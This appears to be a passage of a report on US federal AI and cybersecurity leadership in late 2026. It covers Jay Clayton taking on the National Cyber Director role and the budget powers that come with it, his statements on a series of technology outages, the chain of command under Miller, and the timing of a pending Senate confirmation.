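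DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, noted that the assignment came on top of Clayton's intelligence and AI duties. Unlike the czar's title, the position of National Cyber Director carries a legal role in reviewing other agencies' cybersecurity budgets. Clayton can now question a department's spending on protection against AI-assisted hacking, at least for a while. The power does not extend to the rest of AI policy, such as consumer protection or data centers.

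Clayton's cyber duties leave him less time for a report due in ten weeks. He took over the cyber office after a run of technology failures that included a nationwide halt to air traffic, a global Microsoft Outlook outage and disruptions to the NSA's classified network. On 18 November he told House members that the outages appeared to have unrelated technical causes, and four days later he went on three Sunday television programs and repeated that nobody had coordinated them. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described the turnover as a leadership vacuum at a time when AI-powered threats were growing.

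Formally, Clayton coordinates federal AI policy. How much he can decide without going to Trump depends largely on Miller, who inherited Wiles's place in the chain of command unless Trump changed the arrangement. Miller is best known for immigration policy, and it is not yet clear whether he wants to manage AI as closely as Wiles did.

Davies's confirmation could relieve Clayton of the cyber office before the task force reports. If the Senate does not vote before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, a Democratic majority will make the decision, and its committees will also be able to question Clayton about the report.
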